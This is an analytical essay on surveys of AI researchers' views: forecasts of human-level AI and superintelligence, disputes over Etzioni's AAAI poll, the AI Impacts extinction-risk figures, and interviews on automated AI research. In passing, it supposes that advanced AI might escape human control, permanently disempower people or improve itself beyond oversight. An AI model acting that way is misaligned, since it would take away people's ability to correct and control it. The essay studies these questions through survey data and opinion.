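Dismissal looks much more common in an earlier question about research approaches, where 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, that answer means HLMI is impossible, so all of them should have ticked "never" for every probability in the next question. At most seven did so for the 50% probability. Perhaps some meant that no single method would be enough, or ticked the box in protest and then answered the next question normally. The answers about dates are probably the better guide,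 because respondents had to think about what they were committing themselves to.

Even 17.8% is far below the 41% who voted "never" at Dartmouth. As with the Oxford poll, different wording may explain much of the drop. Alternatively, the people who would have ticked "never" may not have replied.

### The people who did not reply

Müller and Bostrom quote a refusal from Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and was a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference. He wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided, thought it showed no understanding of AI's record of failure, and called the exercise a waste of time.

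Dreyfus could have ticked "never", and the pollsters had anticipated skeptics like him. They asked the TOP100 group to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But in the same letter they told recipients that the results would appear in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. This undid some of their careful wording of the questionnaire, since a skeptic could see what the answers were for. Response rates were also much higher in the two groups that had attended the pollsters' own conferences.

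To test for bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people at random from those who had not replied, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from TOP100 put a 50% chance of HLMI about 25 years earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI put it 55 years later than the median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that these replies did not support the worry that the majority who had not responded expected HLMI later, though they admitted that the sample was very small. Muehlhauser, who considered only the two TOP100 replies, thought they weren't much but were "some evidence".

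The follow-up emails provide little evidence about the researchers who did not respond. Twenty-five of the 28 people contacted again still did not answer, and those who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the poll were the least likely to be persuaded by another email. If half of the 71 TOP100 members who did not respond thought HLMI impossible, then more than a third of the whole group did, which is not far from the Dartmouth result. Nobody has shown that they did think so, and lack of time is probably the most common reason eminent professors ignore questionnaires. But the poll cannot rule out this possibility, so it cannot establish that outright dismissal was rare among leading researchers.

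In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) draws only what he calls a weak conclusion from the results, that HLMI has a fair chance of arriving by the middle of the century and might arrive much sooner or much later. He warns about small samples, selection bias and the general unreliability of such opinions. He also thinks the respondents were too confident, because a 10% chance that HLMI will still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, seems too low to him. The joint paper goes further, concluding that experts think superintelligence is "likely to come in a few decades" and may well be bad for humanity.

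### Etzioni's single question

Etzioni objected that Bostrom's "main source of data on the advent of human-level intelligence" was surveys like this one. In March 2016, at his request, the AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows, people it has honoured for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The survey had one question, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces. The question named Bostrom and his book, quoted his definition of superintelligence, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

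Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%.

| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

The ten-year window closed in March 2026, with AI far more capable than in 2016 but still short of Bostrom's definition.

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, in an article called "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which puts the 54 Fellows who chose "more than 25 years" with the 20 who chose "never", or 92.5% of the replies. But the 54 can also be grouped with the six who expected superintelligence within 25 years, since all 60 thought it would come. That group makes up 75% of the 80 replies. Both figures are correct,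 and which grouping is better depends on what the 54 had in mind.

They may have meant very different things. One Fellow commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never." A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045, the year of Kurzweil's singularity, would have had to choose the same answer, because 2045 was 29 years away. The survey therefore could not separate Kurzweil's supporters from people who thought he was wrong by hundreds of years. Another option, such as "in more than 100 years", would have largely fixed this.

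The press simplified the result further. In *A.I. Experts*, an article for the website Inverse, Brown told readers "Not to Worry, the Singularity Is Still Decades Away", although the Fellows had not answered a question about either the singularity or worry.

### The reply from Dafoe and Russell

One of the 54, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, objected in public. He had chosen "more than 25 years", and he was also one of the most prominent researchers warning about the dangers of advanced AI. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that Etzioni had completely misconstrued Russell's answer. By Etzioni's reasoning, neither Russell nor Bostrom believed that superintelligence was a threat, since Bostrom also gave more weight to late dates than the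 experts he had polled.

Dafoe and Russell's main point is that the survey never asked about danger. A Fellow can expect superintelligence in sixty years and be very worried about it, or expect it in fifteen and look forward to it. They compare the case to climate change, where few people would ignore a catastrophe because most of the damage was more than 25 years off. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already predicted HLMI later than AI scientists tend to, but called for research to begin at once because the work of making it safe would, in its view, itself take decades. The blog Slate Star Codex pointed out that popular accounts often equate expecting AI soon with thinking it risky, although past research had found only a modest correlation between the two.

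This seems right, and it is enough to discredit Etzioni's headline. A late date might still be a reason to give the problem a lower priority, but that needs a separate argument, which the Fellows' answers do not provide.

Dafoe and Russell cite the earlier poll as evidence that experts were worried. More than half of the TOP100 respondents had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more. This is much closer to the question in Etzioni's headline than anything in his own survey. But with 29 respondents, "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people, and all of them answered on the assumption that HLMI would exist. Some computer scientists had expressed similar concern decades earlier. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, published in 1973, that asked about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs. About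 half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

Dafoe and Russell also suggest that Etzioni could equally have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". This works as a joke, but it overstates the result in the other direction. Etzioni asked for a date, not a probability. A Fellow who thought superintelligence had a 60% chance of arriving in the next two centuries would probably have chosen "more than 25 years", but would not have called it inevitable.

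They counter the 20 "never" answers with an example from physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often this happens. Experts have also been wrong about AI in the other direction. Bostrom notes that researchers in the 1940s often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date had since receded by about a year every year.

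In his response, dated November 2, 2016, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who called Bostrom the "Donald Trump" of AI, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended his article as a contribution of "unique data" on a subject that scientists should assess with data. He did not explain why people who put superintelligence more than 25 years away should be counted as seeing no threat. In a later article, summarized in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he proposed warning signs that human-level AI was getting close, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Someone who thought such AI impossible would have no use for warning signs, so Etzioni's own position seems to have been closer to the 54 respondents who answered "more than 25 years" than to the 20 who answered "never."

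### Comparing the two polls

Dafoe and Russell argue that Etzioni's results are "entirely consistent" with the earlier ones. They were not neutral judges, since Dafoe was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. But a rough check supports their claim. The typical TOP100 respondent gave even odds of HLMI by 2050, and even odds that superintelligence would follow within thirty years, which puts superintelligence around 2080 or later. Such a person would have answered Etzioni's question in 2016 with "more than 25 years", as most of the Fellows did.

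The same calculation counts against the conclusion of Müller and Bostrom's paper. A date around 2080 was nearly seventy years away when they polled the TOP100 group, which is a long time to call "a few decades". Their more confident statement about superintelligence relies on the combined sample, and therefore on the people who had come to Oxford to talk about building AGI.

The polls look furthest apart on outright dismissal. A quarter of the Fellows answered "never", while only 4% of the earlier respondents thought HLMI would never become more likely than not. The polls asked about different levels of ability, which could explain much of the gap. HLMI only has to match a typical worker in most professions, while superintelligence has to be much smarter than the best people in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. A researcher might expect machines to take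 over accounting, driving and most office work by 2040, but doubt that any machine will ever be a far better diplomat or novelist than the best human ones. That researcher would answer 2040 in the first poll and "never" in the second while holding the same views.

The polls also differed in their audiences and the form of their questions. Müller and Bostrom let people spread their uncertainty over several dates and did not offer "never" as an answer about superintelligence. Etzioni's Fellows had to choose a single answer. Some of the 20 who chose "never" may have thought superintelligence merely unlikely, since someone who gave it a 20% chance of ever arriving had no better answer available.

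Etzioni's 25% is still the more useful number for judging how many senior researchers rejected superintelligence altogether, because the AAAI chose its Fellows for their work in AI, not for their interest in superintelligence. But because 113 Fellows did not reply, the true share could be anywhere between 10% and 69%. It is hard to guess which way the non-respondents leaned. Some may have ignored the question because they thought it silly, as Dreyfus ignored the earlier poll, but Fellows who disagreed with Bostrom may also have been more likely to reply, since the question named him.

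## The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors

Müller and Bostrom's survey received 170 replies and Etzioni's received 80. In 2016 AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, began a series of much larger surveys of people chosen only because they had published at leading AI conferences. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. It produced the widely repeated estimates of a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047 and a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it.

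These surveys are strong evidence against the claim that most AI researchers dismiss radical forecasts. They are much less reliable for predicting when anything will happen, because the respondents' dates moved by decades when the wording of the questions changed.

### Who took part

The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, the best-known machine learning conferences. In 2016, 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied (22%). In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 people (17%) took part. In 2023, it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose address it could find. Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 did not work, and 2,778 people replied, 15% of those with working addresses.

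Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the 2023 results in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues followed in October 2025 under the same title and added the 2022 results. AI Impacts has also published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Judging by the title, the forecast dates seem to have moved earlier again. The 2023 round is the largest of the four.

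The questionnaire was long, so most respondents saw only a randomly chosen part of it. In 2023, for instance, 1,714 people gave usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). Some critics took the smaller numbers to mean people had skipped questions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace replies that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

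AI Impacts also varied the wording at random. Half the respondents got fixed-year questions and estimated the probability of an event within a given number of years, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40. The other half got fixed-probability questions and estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

### How the answers became one curve

Either way, each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged all the curves year by year. They used the gamma distribution, a standard formula with two adjustable numbers, which produces a curve that starts at zero in the survey year and rises towards 100%.

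The published date of 2047 for HLMI is the year when the average of 1,714 probability curves reaches 50%. People often call it the median forecast, although it need not match the date that the middle respondent would give. For example, if three people gave HLMI a 95%, a 45% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2047, the average would be 50% and the group's date would be 2047, even though the middle person thought HLMI was slightly less likely than not to arrive by then.

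The method handles outright dismissal better than Müller and Bostrom's, which left "never" out of its averages. In 2023, Grace and colleagues replaced answers of "never" or "infinity" with 100 million years, which keeps the respondent's curve close to zero over any period of practical interest. But the method could hide doubters who answered in percentages. A respondent who gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 8% within 20 and 10% within 40 may well think it will probably never come, but the fitted curve still eventually climbs to 100%, as every gamma curve does.

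### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a much stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same test to every occupation.

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL |
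|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The date for even odds of HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT came out. The change of sample does not explain the jump, because in 2023 respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same date as the others. The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, respondents do not seem to have based their HLMI dates on their forecasts for individual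 tasks.

The HLMI and FAOL dates also contradict each other. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, deciding whether to operate, operating and talking to families. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of the surgeon's tasks too. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, yet the respondents put it 69 years later. Earlier surveys also had a large gap, of 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. In 2023, even the dates for surgeons and AI researchers, two of the occupations that AI Impacts asked about separately, fell after the HLMI date.

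The two dates come from different random subsets of respondents, so any given respondent may not have been inconsistent. But random subsets this large should have similar opinions overall. AI Impacts would presumably have got a date near 2047 if it had asked all 2,778 people about tasks, and a date near 2116 if it had asked them all about jobs.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. That could account for some of the difference, though respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption to add 69 years. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, even though the instructions for both questions were to think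 about feasibility and to set aside work, such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, most often one in computing or mathematics, close to their own. So they had just been thinking about the jobs hardest to automate when they answered the FAOL question. Respondents who got the HLMI question saw only a definition, and may have pictured an ordinary task.

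The form of the question also affected the dates. People who answered fixed-probability questions put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who answered fixed-year questions put them 34 years away, in 2057. AI Impacts also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extrapolating that progress linearly gives a median of 19 years to human level, or 2042.

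One population of researchers thus gave 2040, 2042, 2047, 2057 or 2116, depending on how AI Impacts asked. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Anyone who cites 2116 to show that AI researchers reject Kurzweil, or 2040 to show that they nearly agree with him, is choosing among answers that the respondents held loosely. The narrower forecasts have also had mixed accuracy. The 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2050, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

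### What would follow human-level AI

The respondents were less dismissive of an intelligence explosion than the AAAI panel had been in 2009. In 2023, about 300 of them read a short version of the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument "about even" odds of being broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022.

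Respondents also estimated what would happen within 2 years and 30 years after HLMI. In 2023, the median respondent gave explosive technological progress a 20% chance within 2 years and an 80% chance within 30. For machines vastly better than people at all professions, the figures were 10% and 60%. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll had given superintelligence 5% and 50% over the same periods, although HLMI in that poll meant a less capable machine.

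AI Impacts also asked respondents about a problem raised by Stuart Russell, who had objected to how Etzioni interpreted Russell's survey answer. Russell worried that a highly capable machine would deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and might ruin things that people care about but forgot to mention. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

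A larger majority, 70%, wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined safety research broadly, including work on making AI systems easier to understand as well as research on threats to human survival. Respondents could therefore want more of it without expecting a catastrophe.

### The extinction figures

In 2023 each respondent received one of three questions about extinction. Nearly all respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad.

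| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" for humanity in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

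For the first wording, the mean is more than three times the median because a few high answers pull it up. Suppose nine people answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 80%. The median is the fifth answer, 5%, and the mean is 16.2%, as in the survey. If the most worried person had said 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to 9.6% and the median would not change. No low answer can pull the mean down as far, since answers can't go below 0%. The median therefore better describes a typical researcher, while the mean reflects a minority who are very worried.

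People asked about extinction through loss of control of AI, in the second row, gave higher probabilities than people asked about extinction from AI by any route. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of those routes. The same thing happened in 2022, and in 2023 the difference between the means was larger than chance would usually produce. Perhaps mentioning a specific cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Respondents seem to hold the percentages about as loosely as the dates.

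When AI Impacts asked how far concerns about future risks from AI arise from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Respondents did not agree on slowing down either; 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. Opinion may have shifted since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

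### The dispute over bias

After the preprint appeared in January 2024, news outlets reported in their headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gathered objections from other researchers.

One criticism of the surveys concerned their funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has come to treat AI as a threat to human survival. Grace replies in the FAQ that money for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money went on paying respondents $50 each, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it. The questions and anonymized answers are public, so outsiders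 can check them, though they cannot check anyone's motives.

Thomas Dietterich, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel and later the association's president, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that HLMI would one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. Müller and Bostrom had faced the same complaint, and it is true of the questions about the intelligence explosion and the long-run effects of HLMI. The three extinction questions are about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" and do not assume HLMI. Their means were higher than that of the question with the assumption, so the assumption does not seem to have inflated the 5% figure.

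Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. They are also vague about the outcome, since "severe disempowerment" could cover a world in which everyone survives but machines make the decisions. Grace concedes in the FAQ that respondents may have put only a small part of their 5% on literal extinction, in which case the headlines about AI wiping out humanity were misleading.

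Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she does not generally answer emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspected that busy senior people would be missing from the results, and noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues confirmed the first suspicion by looking up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who had not replied. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. But opinions varied little with citations. About 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with over 1,000 citations and 56% of those with over 10,000. Researchers with more than twenty years in their field were somewhat less worried, at 48%.

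Citation counts and similar facts cannot show whether worried people were more likely to respond. AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias by inviting people to a survey on "the future of AI progress" without describing the topic further, although the email also linked to earlier surveys. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Another 492 people opened the questionnaire but answered no questions.

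Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, compared with 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to join a survey to promote their opinion of it, so this nearly rules out the idea that committed worriers produced the 5% figure. It does not address the opposite bias, from people like Dietterich and Dreyfus who refuse because they find such questions misguided.

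In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who did not want to take part in its survey to explain why. Only twelve answered, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Grace notes that this small poll would put such objectors at roughly a tenth of non-respondents, but she thinks the true share is probably lower. If it were a tenth, objectors would make up 8.5% of the 18,459 researchers AI Impacts reached. If all of them would have put the risk at zero, and everyone else thinks like the people who replied, the median for the whole group would be at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which is still 5% according to the FAQ.

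In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 authors from the two original conferences about the long-run effects of HLMI. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than AI Impacts' 5%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* points out that the question was similar but not identical. The difference matters a good deal to anyone using the number in a calculation, but little to whether researchers rule out catastrophe.

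Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. They surely had not, and AI Impacts did not ask them to. The questionnaire for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* took about 15 minutes and asked for "current best guesses". Grace argues that even guesses can refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* quotes her remark to New Scientist that most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible" that advanced AI destroys humanity. The data support this modest conclusion, which she said was more telling than the exact percentage.

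### How many answered zero, or close to it

Grace and colleagues explain how they treated "never" answers about HLMI but do not report how many there were. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, which sets a loose limit on the number. A majority of respondents cannot have ruled HLMI out, because the average could then never have reached 50%, but a sizeable minority could have. For example, if 20% had ruled it out, the other 80% would have had to give it an average chance of 62.5% by 2047, which is possible.

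On the first wording of the extinction question, the median answer was 5% and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. People usually answer in round numbers, so that span almost certainly ran from 1% to 20%, and about a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less. For extinction within 100 years, the span was 19.9 points, presumably from 0.1% to 20%, so about a quarter gave 0.1% or less, which is close to outright dismissal. On the long-run effects of HLMI, 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcomes, so at most 36% gave the worst outcome zero probability.

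The share of near-dismissals could be larger if doubters were less likely to reply. But about two in five nonrespondents would have to put the risk at zero for the whole field's median to fall to 1%.

Some of the 5% answers may be near-dismissals. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates put the risk of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that this happened in her survey, because someone who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. That is a good answer to the worry about rounding, but it is less convincing for people who have no number in mind and write 5% to mean "unlikely".

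A yes-or-no question produced a much more skeptical result. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers who publish on language processing whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. 36% agreed and 64% disagreed, even though such a catastrophe could fall well short of extinction. The two groups work in different parts of AI, but the form of the question probably matters too. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% can give that figure when asked for a probability, but may well say no when asked whether the catastrophe is plausible.

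## Researchers' reasons for doubting or expecting an intelligence explosion

The AI Impacts surveys collected dates and probabilities from thousands of researchers, but few reasons. The 2009 AAAI panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion but did not explain why. In 2025 the AAAI published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

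Few researchers who doubt an intelligence explosion seem to think that AI could never improve itself. In the most detailed interviews, most doubts concerned what today's AI still lacks and what would slow progress later. Many of the doubters nonetheless thought self-improving AI was dangerous.

### A method and a date

The AAAI question was about one method, scaling up, which means building larger systems of the same kind with more data and computing power. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more idea, and expects somebody to have it within five years, would answer "very unlikely". So would a researcher who thinks AGI will take two centuries or will never exist. Because the question was not about dates, the answers don't distinguish between these researchers.

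Headlines nevertheless reported the result as doubt that AGI was near. The mistake is easy to make because the companies promising AGI soon were spending enormous sums on scaling. AGI will be late if scaling fails and nobody finds another method, but the failure to find one is a separate prediction, and Kurzweil's theory depends on engineers finding a new method whenever an old one runs out. What counts as a current approach is also unclear. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a language model that checks its own work and operates other software is a larger version of the old kind or something new.

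Two other surveys suggest that many researchers doubt existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, without thinking AGI remote or impossible. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about AGI, defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. 27% agreed that existing methods can produce it, close to the AAAI result, and 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", so at least 31% agreed with neither statement. Tech Brew (2025) reported another survey in which 51% of AI researchers called AGI inevitable and 24% disagreed, again with no date given.

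### Twenty-five interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 people, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and four used to. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the other five worked at other firms or at nonprofits.

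The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", including papers by critics. Eight came from conference workshops, including one on models that improve themselves, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviewers looked for people who disagreed with one another, but nearly everyone they interviewed had some connection with the subject, so the interviews are poor evidence of how many researchers accept each argument, though they are good evidence of what the arguments are.

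Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they did not necessarily predict an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, "faster and better than the last time", until the process no longer needs people. They defined AI that automates research much more loosely, as any system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. Interviewees could worry about such systems for other reasons. Eighteen suggested that these systems would speed up every other danger, and 17 suggested that laws and institutions would fall behind.

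Sixteen of the 25 interviewees doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, and at least 11 of those 16 also named automated AI research among the worst risks. These 11 fit both of the groups into which writers on the subject sometimes divide people, "transformationalists" (who expect AI to remake the world) and "skeptics". It is clearer to ask what people disagree about: whether self-improving AI is possible, how soon it will come, or what trajectory progress would follow afterwards.

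Researchers disagreed least about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though elsewhere the paper gives the number who denied the possibility as one. Two also disliked the term "intelligence explosion". The others were willing to discuss one as if it would follow naturally from automating AI research, but they differed widely about when and how fast it would happen.

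### How close AI is to doing the research

Researchers disagree about timing largely because they disagree about whether AI can have good ideas. Seventeen interviewees described the same early steps, in which AI speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project, then runs whole projects. One company researcher thought the last step would be short, because a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine learning research.

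One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Building a model involves many choices, such as training settings, and the professor expected AI to search through them, measure the results and keep improving. This would require an enormous amount of trial and error, but no new theory of intelligence.

A PhD student replied, in effect, that important advances don't come from this kind of search. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few change the field, but even experts with decades of experience often can't tell beforehand which are which. A model trained on existing research tends to learn what is typical, so the student expected it to produce ordinary ideas.

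Fifteen of the 25 researchers made some distinction between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. The fifteen included both people who expected an intelligence explosion and people who doubted it. Two of them thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was discarding the bad ones.

The company researcher who had stressed coding also thought judgment was the key, because AI must be able to evaluate and rank its own answers before it can improve without help. The researcher believed that models could not do this until recently, and that once they can, human researchers' time will no longer limit progress. This account is plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer quickly. It is less convincing for the ideas the PhD student had in mind, because the only way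 to check some of them is to train a new model.

Several interviewees named results that would change their minds. Eight mentioned progress in coding, and some of them cited METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. At the time, AI could do software tasks that take a person an hour or two. The company researcher thought another five doublings might bring this to 40 hours, and said that if the trend held, "you can put it on a calendar". However, METR measures how long tasks take, and a 40-hour programming job may require less originality than coming up with an idea in five minutes.

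### What could slow an explosion down

Even if AI learns to do all the work of AI researchers, progress might not speed up very much. The most common reason interviewees gave for this doubt, mentioned in 11 interviews, was a shortage of computing power. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, and automating the researchers does not supply more chips or make the experiments finish sooner.

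Suppose a project takes ten months, six for thinking and programming and four for waiting while experiments run. If AI does the thinking and programming a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over four months. That makes research about two and a half times as fast, which is a large gain but far less than a hundredfold.

Some interviewees saw limits on computing power as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent an explosion. An AI that can only carry out instructions will soon have to wait for experiments to finish. One with good research judgment could get more from the same chips by choosing smaller or more informative experiments, and might need fewer of them. The dispute about ideas therefore affects the trajectory as well as the timing.

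Five interviewees said that data could limit self-improvement. One of them, who worked at an AI company, saw no other obstacle but thought that data "determines the ceiling." Once a model has learned everything useful in its data, more training on the same data cannot improve it much.

Field and colleagues also cite François Chollet, an AI researcher, among critics who argue that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns would prevent a rapid rise beyond human control. Diminishing returns could prevent an explosion even if each AI designs a better successor. If each successor is 50% better at AI research than the last, the newest AI after ten generations is about 58 times as good as the first. But if the easy improvements come first, so that the gain starts at 50% and halves with each generation, ability levels off at about 2.4 times its starting point.

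Nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Progress so far has depended on growing numbers of researchers and chips as well as better ideas, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI improved while the supply of chips stayed the same. AI researcher Vincent Conitzer thinks today's systems have made recursive self-improvement, long an abstract, futuristic idea, plausible. But he also argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that researchers lack clear frameworks even for thinking about its likely outcomes.

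Some researchers who expect AI to automate AI research still reject the idea of a sudden break, including two interviewees at companies trying to automate that research. One complained of "an all or nothing view", in which AI doesn't improve itself today and then one day somebody switches self-improvement on. This researcher thought the change was gradual and that people would be able to watch it happen. The other said that AI might reach such a threshold and turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

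### Company labs and universities

The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. The academics were more divided, and several thought automation would take conceptual breakthroughs. They were also more skeptical of explosive growth and made up most of those who had little concern about automated research. Both groups had exceptions, including the professor who saw no obstacle and the company researcher who expected gradual change.

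Interviewees gave several explanations for the split. A former company researcher stressed that people inside the labs remember first-hand what AI could do two and four years earlier, and remember the arguments that it would get no further, which "just turned out to be false". Academics remember a longer history, in which AI repeatedly fell short of what was promised.

Social pressure may widen the gap between researchers at companies and those in universities. At the companies, managers encourage staff to discuss self-improving AI. One PhD student said academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing funding. A professor described skepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticize seem not to know enough. If these accounts are right, some academics may take the idea more seriously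 than they let on.

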